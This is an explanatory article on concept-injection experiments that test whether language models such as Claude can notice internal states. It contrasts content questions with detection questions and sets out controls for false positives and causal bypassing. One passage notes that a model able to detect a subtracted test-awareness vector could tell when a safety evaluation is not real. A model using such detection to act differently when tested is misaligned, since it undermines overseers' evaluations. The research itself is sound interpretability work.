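# Asking a language model whether it notices an internal state: how the form of the question separates recognition from translation

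## Internal states, self-reports and concept injection

Researchers who study introspection in large language models investigate whether a system such as Claude or Llama can report on its internal states or can only produce sentences that sound like such reports. In much of this work since 2025, they plant a known concept in the model's internal activity while it runs, ask it a question about its own state, and compare the answer with what they planted. The wording of the question matters because a model seems to need less internal processing to answer "What are you thinking about?" correctly than to answer "Do you notice an unexpected thought?"

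Conversation alone cannot show whether a language model introspects, because models learn from text in which people often describe their own thoughts and motives. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this material a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, and a model can follow it whether or not it is one. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and most later experiments in this field build on that paper.

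Researchers can sometimes check a model's account of itself against its internal mechanism. In a case from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

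Researchers use the word "confabulation" for a plausible self-description that is not based on the state it is supposed to describe. The word comes from the study of people and does not imply lying. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) compare confabulation in language models with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people fill in part of the story after the event.

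### From text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, and the sequence of activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean some pattern in these activations.

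A mechanism called attention lets each token position use the activations at earlier positions, but not later ones. A change to the activations in the middle of a question can therefore affect an answer that begins twenty tokens later.

After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A standard formula converts them into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the whole process runs again with that token added to the text. For a yes-or-no question the conversion has a handy consequence. If z stands for a logit, then

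p(yes) / p(no) = e^(z_yes − z_no)

so the difference between the two logits gives the odds directly. A logit difference of 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a difference of 2.3 makes "yes" about ten times as likely as "no". Researchers can use the figure to see a model leaning towards "yes" even on a run where it outputs "no".

They can also look for such a lean before the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from a middle layer. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the early layers often gave nonsense and the middle layers gave a "pretty good guess" that later layers refined. After the words "model with 175", for instance, the lens showed "million" as a provisional answer, but the model's final answer was a comma. Lincroft and colleagues give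 a similar case from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

A provisional answer is only limited evidence. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may depend on information that never appears among the top-ranked tokens. The lens is also known to be less reliable at middle layers, where activations can encode information in a different arrangement from the one the final scoring step uses. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the usual fix, a "tuned lens" that learns a separate correction for each layer.

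Developers train chat models in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and post-training then shapes how the model responds as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Whether or not that theory is right in detail, post-training affects how willing a model is to talk about having thoughts at all, and Lindsey found some older Claude models reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Some developers publish snapshots from each stage of training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) could therefore run the same test on several versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, namely the base model and the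 versions after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of sample answers), direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning.

A chat model generates its reply by continuing text, so an experimenter can write the beginning of the reply, which is called prefilling. Macar and colleagues prefill the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish, which tests whether it can name a concept without first having to report detecting one. Lindsey prefills a complete answer, such as "bread" in reply to an unrelated sentence, and then asks the model whether it meant to say that.

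### Putting "bread" into the activations

Concept injection means adding a vector that stands for a known concept to a model's activations while it runs. The 50 words in Lindsey's main experiments include "bread".

The experimenter first needs a vector for it. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the activation at the last token before the answer begins. The experimenter then does the same for 100 other words, among them desks, gondolas and laughter, and subtracts their average:

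v = activation for "bread" − average activation for the other words

Each of these prompts is a short request in English, and in each the model is about to reply. Subtraction removes most of what they share and leaves, roughly, what is particular to bread. But the chosen token comes just before the model starts talking about bread, so the vector may well include a tendency to produce bread-related words along with anything one would call the concept.

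Other groups build concept vectors differently. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) contrast "Please talk about" a given concept with "Please talk about anything" over many pairs of prompts, and extract the main direction in which the activations differ. They check the vector by adding it while the model writes. A good "cat" vector makes the model bring up cats unprompted. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) take activations from the concept word itself, placed after "Here is a word:". A "bread" vector from one paper is therefore not quite the same as one from another.

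With v in hand, the experimenter starts a new conversation that has nothing to do with bread, waits until the computation reaches a chosen layer, and changes the activation there:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model would have had, α (alpha) is a number that sets the injection's strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection starts at the line break just before the question and continues at every token until the answer is finished. Lederman and Mahowald also ran a version in which the injection stops at the end of the user's question, so nothing is added to the activations while the model writes its answer. A run with the vector is an injection trial, and an otherwise identical run without it is a control trial.

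The choice of layer determines how much more the model can process the added vector. After an injection in an early layer, many later layers can combine the vector with the rest of the context. Near the top of the stack, little processing remains except choosing a word, and Macar and colleagues find it unsurprising that a "bread" vector added there makes the model output "bread". Most experiments inject the vector somewhere past the middle. Lindsey got the best results about two-thirds of the way up, and Macar and colleagues mostly use layer 37 of the 62 in Google's Gemma3-27B, at strength 4.

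A strength of 4 in one paper can't be compared directly with a strength of 4 in another, because papers scale the injected vector differently. Lederman and Mahowald multiply the difference of activations by the strength without rescaling it first. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, scale v to length 1 before multiplying. Rubin and colleagues define strength relative to the length of a typical activation at that layer, so α = 1 adds a vector of that length and α = 4 adds one four times as long.

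Suppose h has typical length and v is at a right angle to it. On Rubin and colleagues' scale, an injection at α = 1 then produces an activation √2, or about 1.4, times as long as the original and 45 degrees away from it. At α = 4, the new activation is √17, or about 4.1, times as long and 76 degrees away. At this strength, what the model had already computed about the conversation is still in the sum, but as a small part of it.

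Very strong injection produces garbled text because the later layers learned to work with the activations that arise in ordinary use, and a large addition can push activations well outside that range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a paper on activation steering (the family of techniques that includes concept injection), links this drift to poor fluency and repetition, and notes that it can build up as the intervention continues from token to token. The kind of damage also depends on the direction of the addition, even among additions that stretch and turn the activations by nearly the same amount, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found.

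Experimenters have to inject the vector at an intermediate strength, because an injection that is too weak has no visible effect and one that is too strong produces garbled answers that are neither "yes" nor "no". Lederman and Mahowald leave garbled answers out when they calculate how often a model detects an injection. That is reasonable, but their rule for which strengths to keep required only that 5% of answers at each layer be coherent, so the detection rate at the highest strengths may be based on a small fraction of the trials.

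### What makes a report introspective

Injection lets the experimenter check a model's self-report against a known change in its activations. If a model outputs "I keep thinking about bread" in an ordinary conversation, nobody knows whether that is true. If the experimenter has just added the bread vector, the report can be compared with that change, and the control trial shows what the model would have produced without it. The prompt is the same in both trials, so a difference between the answers that is larger than chance must come from the change in the activations. Lindsey concedes that a concept vector may carry meanings for the model beyond the intended one, and that nothing like injection occurs in training or normal use.

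A correct answer is not enough for introspection. Lindsey sets further conditions, one of which is that the model must describe its state accurately. Claude's account of carrying the 1 does not meet this condition.

Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the thing it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of network that nearly all current language models use, simply because its developers trained it to output that sentence. The description is then accurate but not grounded, because the model did not inspect its own network to produce it. Injection is well suited to testing for grounding because the experimenter can replace one injected concept, such as bread, with another, such as volcanoes, and see whether the report changes too. But an intervention can also trigger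 an accurate-looking report by a route that goes around the internal state. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, call this "causal bypassing", a term they borrow from Morris and Plunkett. For example, a vector that made "yes" more likely after any question would do this when the model was asked whether it had detected something.

Lindsey's internality condition requires that the path from state to report not run through the model's own visible output. For example, a model under a strong bread injection might write three sentences about sourdough and then say that it seems to be thinking about bread. This report would be accurate and would depend on the injection, but anyone who read the three sentences could have said the same, and the model may also have inferred it from the text. Lindsey therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model reports an injected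 thought before it has mentioned the concept.

A report can meet all of these conditions and still involve very little. Lindsey's example uses the word "love", but bread will do. The experimenter injects the bread vector and asks, "What are you thinking about?" The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer to that question would, and now has to pick the next word. Leave aside the layers in between and a rescaling step at the end, and the effect of the injection on that choice is a line of arithmetic. The model scores each token by multiplying the final activation by a vector w that belongs to the token, so the score for "bread" changes from w·h to

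w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Since v came from a model that was about to talk about bread, w·v is probably positive, so the score for "bread" rises with α. At some strength, "bread" scores higher than every other word, and the model completes the sentence "I am thinking about bread."

That sentence is accurate. It is grounded, because a volcano vector would have produced "volcanoes", and it is internal, because the model could not have inferred the word from what it had already written. Yet the injected state only made a matching word more likely, and the model need not have registered that it was in that state until the sentence was complete. This is translation. In recognition, the model registers some fact about its state before or while it produces the report. To exclude translation, Lindsey adds a fourth condition, that the report derive from a metacognitive representation, meaning an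 internal representation of "a thought about bread" and not only of bread. Lindsey concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of such a representation.

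## Why asking about noticing differs from asking about content

In Lindsey's version of the bread example, an experimenter stimulates neurons that drive a model to say "love", so the model completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word. The report fails the metacognitive condition because the supposed self-knowledge first appears in the report itself.

We can keep the stimulation the same and instead ask whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts. The reply has to begin with "yes" or "no", or words to that effect. Stimulating "love" raises the score for "love", and probably for "heart" and "romance", but "yes" is no more related to love than "no" is, so the stimulation should not change the choice between them. If the model says "no" without the stimulation and "yes" with it, some part of the network must have responded to love being active without a reason in the conversation,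 and that response must have affected the answer. Lindsey describes this as an extra step, in which the model computes whether its internal representations fit the rest of the context.

"What are you thinking about?" is a content question because it asks what the state is about, so the correct answer names it. An indirect question can be answered correctly without naming the state. Most indirect questions in this field take a yes or a no, but Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use one with eleven possible answers in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they add a concept vector at one of these tokens or nowhere. The model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". If they add a vector for love at the token labelled "6", the correct answer is "6", which is as unrelated to love as "yes" would be.

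### A translator and a recogniser

Two imaginary models show the difference between asking about noticing and asking about content. The first, a translator, only turns active concepts into words. The second, a recogniser, does the same but also has an internal variable u, which equals 1 when an active concept is out of place in the conversation and 0 otherwise.

In a simplified example of the content question, each model can end its sentence with only "love" or "nothing". Without injection, the logit for "love" is 4 below the logit for "nothing". Injection adds 6 to the logit for "love" in both models, because they have the same vector in their activations and the same final scoring step. This raises the difference from −4 to 2 and the probability of "love" from about 2% to 88%.

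On the indirect question, both models start with "yes" 3 below "no", a 5% chance of "yes". The love vector adds nothing to either word. In the recogniser, however, u adds 5 to the score for "yes" whenever the question is about the model's own state:

translator: z_yes − z_no = −3

recogniser: z_yes − z_no = −3 + 5u

| Invented example | "Love", no injection | "Love", injection | "Yes", no injection | "Yes", injection |
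|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 2% | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| Recogniser | 2% | 88% | 5% | 88% |

The two models give the same answers to the content question in both conditions, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by asking it, however many times they repeat it. The indirect question separates them, but only when the experimenter compares injection trials with control trials. The recogniser is about 19 times as likely to say "yes" with injection as without it, while the translator is equally likely to say "yes" either way.

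### Four premises

The invented numbers guarantee that only u can raise the chance of "yes". Nobody can stipulate that for a real model, and there the step from "yes" to recognition needs four premises:

- the model says "no" when there is no injection;
- the "yes" comes before the model has mentioned the concept;
- the effect is specific to the question about the model's own state;
- the vector has no direct route to "yes".

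Lindsey states in a parenthesis that the model must say "no" on control trials, but the argument fails without this requirement. The question may invite agreement, particularly if the prompt has just explained that researchers can inject thoughts. If a model says "yes" on 88% of both control and injection trials, its "yes" is no evidence of an injection. The evidence weakens as the false positive rate rises. At a rate of 40%, with "yes" still given on 88% of injection trials, a "yes" would be only 2.2 times as likely on an injection trial as on a control trial.

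If the model mentions the concept before it says "yes", it can infer the answer from its own text. In one of Lindsey's trials, with a vector for amphitheaters, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", then broke off and reported an injected thought. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the logits for the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything.

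Injection might also make "yes" more likely whatever the question is about. The vector may happen to promote agreement, or the disturbance may make the model less confident of any answer it would normally give, including "no". If the love vector adds 5 to the translator's "yes" on every question, the translator's chance of saying "yes" to the indirect question becomes 88%, the same as the recogniser's, although it still has nothing resembling u. An unrelated question, such as whether the moon is made of cheese, distinguishes the two. If "yes" again starts 3 below "no", the biased translator says "yes" 88% of the time, while the recogniser stays at 5%.

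That comparison depends on the starting point. If "yes" began 10 below "no" on the moon question, the same bias would raise it only to 5 below. The model would still say "yes" less than 1% of the time, and an experimenter who looked only at the answers would see no bias. An unrelated question is therefore a fair control only if the model starts about as close to saying "yes" to it as to the indirect question.

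### Causal bypassing

The premise that the vector has no direct route to "yes" is the hardest to check, because it concerns what happens inside the network as well as which answers come out. If the premise is false, a "yes" may be a case of what Morris and Plunkett (2025) named causal bypassing. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives an example without injection. A hint in a prompt may enter the model's reasoning and also make the model mention the hint, without the reasoning causing the mention.

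Morris and Plunkett count the injected-bread report as a bypass too, because the injection may directly cause the model to talk about bread. Under Lindsey's definition, the same report is a translation of the state. The difference depends on what counts as the state. If the state is just an active bread vector, including its tendency to make the model say "bread", then the report did come from the state. If the state is something further, such as bread playing a part in the model's processing, then that tendency may have produced the report without involving the state. The answer to a content question can't show which of these happened.

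Both sides therefore put more weight on detection than on naming, though for different reasons. For Lindsey, detection matters because it bears on metacognitive representation. Morris and Plunkett think this misses the more important point that detection is evidence of grounding, a more basic condition. A vector for all-caps text is unrelated to the concept of receiving an injection, so they could see no way for the vector to make the model report an injection except through the model's altered state. They knew of no other experiment that effectively ruled out a bypass.

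In a comment under Morris and Plunkett's post, Derek Shiller still described a possible route to a "yes" answer, using an analogy. A playwright can win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In the next scene, the neuroscientist Penfield stimulates a subject's brain and asks whether the subject feels anything. The playwright writes "yes" so that the subject can then report seeing an aardvark. The playwright is not seeing an aardvark and has no interest in what the character experiences.

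A love vector might work like the bet. Researchers usually record the vector from a model that is about to talk about the concept, so it may incline the model to bring up love soon, and "yes" is a convenient way to start a reply to a question about injected thoughts. This objection is awkward because such a route satisfies all the other premises. The model says "no" on control trials because it has nothing to bring up. When the vector is injected, "yes" comes before "love". The moon question shows no effect because agreeing that the moon is made of cheese gives the model no opening to talk about love.

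Testing this objection requires a separate control. Lindsey reworded the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could bring up the injected concept after "no" as well as after "yes". The results were similar. A reply to Shiller proposed a stricter test, in which the experimenter tells the model that the injected thoughts are about some concept X and then injects a different one, such as love. An inclination to talk about love should then favour "no", since "yes" would lead to talking about X.

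Shiller accepted Lindsey's follow-up as decent evidence but asked for caution and more experiments. Morris and Plunkett have added a note to their post saying that even detection might not avoid the problem. They also concede that nobody can yet change one aspect of a model's state and guarantee that nothing else changes, so each such test depends partly on judging which routes are plausible.

### How little the model needs to notice

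Even if all four premises hold, a "yes" establishes less than the love example suggests. The recogniser in the toy example has no representation as specific as "a thought about love". Its variable u has only two values and would also equal 1 for thoughts about bread or volcanoes. Lindsey allows that the recognition may capture only one property of the thought, such as its being unusual in the context.

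Asking what the thought is about, once the model has said "yes", doesn't test recognition, because the translator can answer questions about content too. A model that combined u with the translator's mechanism could say "Yes, I detect an injected thought about love", and only the "yes" would depend on recognition. Lindsey accepts this point and calls it unsurprising that a model talks about the concept once it has noticed that something is there.

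Translation without recognition can be very informative, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, use it deliberately. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) take an activation from one run of a model and insert it into a second run, replacing a meaningless placeholder in the user's message. They begin the reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" and the model finishes it with a description, in ordinary language, of whatever the activation encodes.

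The model may also add things that were never in the activation. If the summary reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have encoded only the mountain, and the model may have added the rest out of writing habit. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each word with and without the inserted activation, much as other experimenters compare injection trials with control trials. When tested on descriptions of events in a text-based game, their method recovered 60% to 80% of the information about an object's state, about as good a result as that of a linear probe (a simple classifier for activations) trained on 100 examples.

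In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalise the idea and call it "translating". They insert activations into prompts designed to bring out particular information, such as "The capital of X is". In one demonstration, they examined the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successively later layers. The descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander.

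The model that describes an activation can be different from the model that produced it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got more expressive descriptions by using Vicuna 13B, a larger chat model, in place of Vicuna 7B. A correct description in such a case cannot involve the second model recognising its own state, because the state came from another model. Lindsey says that both methods "trick" a model into analysing its internal states without being aware of doing so. The prompts help to explain why. A reply that begins by promising to summarise a message presupposes that there is a message, and "I am thinking about" presupposes a thought, so the model only has to fill in the content. An indirect question leaves open whether there is anything to report.

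### Higher-order thoughts

Lindsey's condition closely resembles an idea in the philosophy of consciousness. Lindsey notes that a metacognitive representation is sometimes called a "higher-order thought", a term from that field. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts from the idea that a mental state is conscious only if one has some awareness of being in it. On Rosenthal's own theory, that awareness is a separate thought that one is in the state, and this second thought is seldom conscious itself.

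The theory explains what people do when they report a thought. According to Rosenthal's *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (2025), someone who says "It's raining" expresses a thought about the weather, while someone who says "I think it's raining" expresses a thought about having that thought. One sentence can be true while the other is false. Rosenthal and Weisberg state the general rule in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2008) as "Reports express HOTs" (higher-order thoughts). "I am thinking about love" has the form of such a report. If Lindsey is right about the example, the model produced that form without the higher-order thought.

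Rosenthal also observes that whenever it is appropriate to say one of the two sentences about rain, it is about equally appropriate to say the other, and that switching between them becomes second nature for human speakers. Rosenthal uses this to explain how people come to have higher-order thoughts at all. A language model could make the same switch just by learning a pattern of wording from human writers, who move freely between talking about a thing and saying that they are thinking about it. Manson (2002), in *What does language tell us about consciousness?*, doubts the inference even for people, because "I think" can express a thought without asserting that one has it.

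On this view, the indirect question has an advantage that does not depend on any numbers. No sentence about love is interchangeable with "Yes, I notice an unexpected thought", so a model cannot produce that answer by adding "I think" to the front of a sentence about love.

Rosenthal's theory matches Lindsey's condition only loosely. It is about what makes a state conscious, and Lindsey does not claim that the models are conscious. Rosenthal also accepts that a higher-order thought can misdescribe its target or have no target. In change blindness, for example, a person who misses an obvious change in an object may still seem to see the old feature while the visual system already registers the new one. On this view, a model that says "yes" on a control trial could have a real higher-order thought about a state that never occurred. Lindsey's accuracy condition excludes such a case.

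The variable u resembles metacognition, which Rosenthal distinguishes from higher-order thought and describes as the capacity to monitor and assess what one knows. He points out that people can monitor states they are wholly unaware of. For example, when the solution to an abandoned problem suddenly comes to mind, unconscious thinking must have led to it, and something must have checked the steps for relevance. A check on whether active concepts fit the conversation could work the same way, without any thought that one is thinking about love.

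The answer alone also doesn't show whether u represents a state or only responds to it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compare this distinction to one in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer uses its activations, but whether any can also obtain and act on descriptions of them is an open question. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that printed a report whenever an activation exceeded some threshold could detect injections reliably without monitoring the state as such.

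Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Zou and colleagues accept detection as introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and does not directly translate the change into an answer. *Latent Introspection* claims less for its findings. They fit a first-order account, in which the injection leaves a trace in the activations and the model uses that trace when it answers, and none of them requires a process that represents the state as a state. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even such a process would not be enough, because a system can represent its own mental states and use them to guide its behaviour without genuinely introspecting. Lindsey has only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and leaves finding one to later work.

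## Anthropic's injected-thought experiment and its question wordings

Lindsey tried the indirect question on nine Claude models, in experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. The two newest and most capable models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, gave the best results. Lindsey used several wordings, and a "yes" to one is much better evidence of recognition than a "yes" to another.

In the main prompt, Lindsey writes as an interpretability researcher who can see inside the model's network, has found patterns that correspond to concepts, and can inject these "thoughts" into the model's mind. Lindsey tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and that the other half are controls. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, Lindsey asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

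This prompt nearly invites a "yes". A model that guessed according to the stated odds would claim an injected thought on half of the control trials, but Lindsey counted 0 false positives in 100 control trials with the Claude models that Anthropic has released. Every control trial uses the same text, so the runs differ only in the random choice of tokens. The absence of a false "yes" in 100 runs suggests that the probability of one is below about 3% per run.

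In a first demonstration, Lindsey subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt written in capital letters. With this "all caps" vector injected, Opus 4.1 began by reporting what appeared to be an injected thought, then connected it with loudness or shouting. Lindsey chose the prompts and strengths for such demonstrations by hand. The systematic test used 50 randomly selected words, such as dust, secrecy and volcanoes.

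### What counted as a success

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, include a claim that the model noticed an injected thought, and correctly name the concept or something closely related. The claim had to come before the concept word or along with it. An answer failed if it opened with "bread", or if it denied an injection, mentioned bread and only then reported a thought about bread.

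One example of an acceptable answer in the grading instructions, "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept word, is less strict than the rule itself. It contains no "yes", and translation could produce it as easily as "I am thinking about bread". The example may have made little difference in practice, since all five sample successes for this test open with a claim to notice or detect something, but anyone repeating the study should still drop it.

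Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials when the vector was injected at strength 2, about two-thirds of the way up the network. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so 20% means about ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate between 11% and 33%. The 20% is also the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so it is probably a little too high.

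Suppose the detection rate is 20% and the highest plausible false positive rate is 3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" means at least an 87% chance that a vector was present. A "no" raises the chance that the trial was a control only from 50% to about 55%.

The 20% counts only trials in which Opus 4.1 both said "yes" and named the injected concept correctly. If it said "yes" with a bread vector injected and then named apples, the trial counted as a failure, even though the "yes" was right and the argument for recognition depends only on the "yes". The true detection rate may therefore be higher. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* quotes the same figure as an "introspection rate".

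Correctly naming the concept adds little evidence of recognition, since a model that only translates its internal state into words could name it too. Naming would help rule out lucky guesses, but there were no false positives, so there were hardly any to rule out. Lederman and Mahowald later scored detection and naming separately in open models and found that the two did not always occur together.

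### How the other trials failed

When vectors were injected at low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied detecting anything. Some of those vectors may have been too weak to notice, but some concepts went undetected at strengths where others were detected.

The failure with the vector for oceans was more telling. Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector was strong enough to put the ocean into the answer, but the model still said it detected no injected thought. The translator in the earlier toy example would do the same. Lindsey allows that some recognition may have occurred but been masked by something else, such as a trained tendency to refuse.

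At high injection strengths, the concept took over the answer. Under the dust vector, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and under the vegetables vector it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Lindsey calls this "brain damage". Injection in the later layers produced answers like the amphitheater example, in which the model reported a thought only after it had written the word.

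### Changing the question

Lindsey also asked two content questions, "What are you thinking about right now?" and "What's going on in your mind right now?", without first explaining injection. He injected the vector at every token position. An answer counted as a success only if the model described itself as thinking about the concept, not if it merely mentioned it. Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 succeeded significantly more often than the other models.

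Lindsey concedes that an impulse to talk about the concept could explain these answers, but still thinks the gap between models suggests that they introspect to different degrees. The same gap would appear if some models were simply more willing to talk about having thoughts.

Another experiment used a content question to check that injection does not just make the model misread its input. The researchers gave the model an unrelated sentence and added the concept vector at its tokens. One prompt asked the model which word it thought about as it read the sentence, and another asked it to repeat the sentence. A judge matched the model's answer to the first prompt with the closest of ten words, so chance was 10%. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

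All the models did well above chance at getting both right, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. But both prompts ended with "Answer immediately", and the Opus models did substantially worse when Lindsey removed those words.

The indirect question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" does not mention injection. Opus 4.1 answered "yes" 20% of the time without a vector and 42% of the time with one injected at the layer and strength that had worked best before. Lindsey considered the answers suggestive of introspection in only 2 of the 50 injection trials. With the amphitheaters vector, the model described architectural spaces "layered within my processing", and with the memories vector, it described different textures of remembering.

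Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the main prompt makes the model better at detecting injections. That may be right, but counting only the answers that relate to the concept again mixes naming the concept with noticing the injection. By the logic of the indirect question, the extra "yes" answers matter even when they don't name a concept.

They are weak evidence for a different reason. Going from 20% to 42% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.9, a rise of about 1.1 in the logit difference. A slight push towards "yes" on every question could produce that rise. As with the moon question, the same push would hardly change the answers where the model starts out sure of "no". A fair control would need unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 already says "yes" about a fifth of the time.

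The same small increase in the odds of "yes" could not easily explain the main result. Raising the chance of "yes" from 3% to 20% requires about an eightfold increase in the odds, and more if the starting chance is lower. So either the two prompts differ in more than their starting chance of "yes", or the vector has a larger effect when the prompt mentions injected thoughts.

In the last variant, Lindsey tests Derek Shiller's playwright objection by asking the model, if it detects nothing, to "tell me about a concept of your choice". If most of the original "yes" answers came from an inclination to bring up the concept, many of them should have become "no". Opus 4.1 still detected the concept in 18% of 50 trials, or nine, where the original rate would give ten. This counts against Shiller's explanation as the main one, although a fall of a third would be easy to miss with so few trials. It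 would also help to know how often the model said "no" and then chose the injected concept as its topic.

### Unrelated questions and vectors without a word

To test for a bias toward answering yes, Lindsey injected the same concept vectors while asking the model 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Ten are factual questions. Five of these ask whether people can breathe underwater unaided, whether the sun is the largest star, whether penguins live at the North Pole, whether the stomach can digest glass, and whether Australia is bigger than Asia. The other five factual questions ask whether spiders have six legs, whether the equator is the hottest place on Earth, whether the Great Wall is visible from the moon, whether diamonds can burn in a household fire, and whether snakes have eyelids.

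The remaining ten questions ask whether the model remembers past conversations, is human, can smell or hear, gets tired, can open the user's files, has a body, can make phone calls, knows what the user looks like, can predict the future, or takes a special interest in fruits.

Injection did not increase the rate of "yes" answers to these questions. As the strength rose, the model mentioned the injected concept more often. Its answers were still clear at strength 2 but became incoherent at high strengths. The unchanged rate of "yes" answers rules out a bias toward "yes" strong enough to overturn a firm "no" on any subject. Later researchers have challenged the control because the model is so sure of these answers that a weaker bias might not change them.

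Lindsey also injected random vectors, which represent no particular concept. They had no effect on detection when they were the size of a concept vector at strength 2. Opus 4.1 reported injected thoughts only when the random vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on 9 of 100 trials. If the model were responding only to the size of the disturbance, a random vector should have worked as well as a concept vector of the same size.

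The 9% for random vectors counts only claims of detection, because a random vector has no correct name. The 20% for concept vectors also requires the correct name and would be higher if wrong names counted, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The model claimed detection in nine of 100 trials with random vectors and in none of 100 control trials, a difference unlikely to be chance. But the unrelated questions were asked with concept vectors injected, so they don't show whether a random vector of this size makes the model more likely to say yes to any question.

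At strength 4, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one. Shiller's explanation does not easily account for this result, since subtracting the bread vector should make the model less likely to talk about bread. The words Opus 4.1 gave under random and subtracted vectors followed no pattern and included "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects the model made them up, but points out that the detection may still be genuine.

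Anthropic tested the safety of Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly by subtracting a vector for the model's awareness of being tested. A commenter on a LessWrong post about Lindsey's paper pointed out that this becomes a poor way to convince models that a test is real if they can detect the subtracted vector.

Lindsey compared how well Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts from five categories, using 50 vectors each for famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model had some success with every category and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey infers that any anomaly detector in the model may be sensitive only to certain directions. It would also have to take the prompt into account, because normal activations depend on the text. Training never includes injection, so any such detector must have developed for some other purpose. Macar and colleagues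 later traced part of the circuit.

### Willingness to say "yes" in other models

Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" models. They share their pre-training with the released models, but Anthropic post-trained them to avoid refusals. Some often claimed to detect a thought on control trials, and helpful-only Opus 4 most often named an apple or an elephant. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still scored significantly higher on injection trials than on controls.

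Base models also had fairly high false positive rates, and none achieved a net score above zero. Lindsey calculates this score by subtracting the false positive rate from the rate of correct identification. A correct identification requires naming the injected concept, while a false positive requires only claiming to notice one. A base model that usually named the wrong concept could therefore score below zero even if it said "yes" more often with injection than without it. The scores show that base models do badly at the whole task, but not that their "yes" answers are unrelated to injection.

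### "Did you mean to say that?"

The second indirect question concerns an intention. Lindsey gives the model a sentence, such as one about a hiker following trail markers, and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey then prefills the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asks in the next turn, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Claude models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident. Lindsey can make a model accept the word as its own by adding the bread vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the reply. This works even though "bread" is already in the transcript, because the model processes the whole conversation when it answers.

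The question is indirect because neither answer names bread, and the bread vector has no obvious connection to "I meant it" or "it was an accident". Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentence and word in four conditions and measured how often the model said the word was an accident.

| Injected vector | Position of the injection | Result in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
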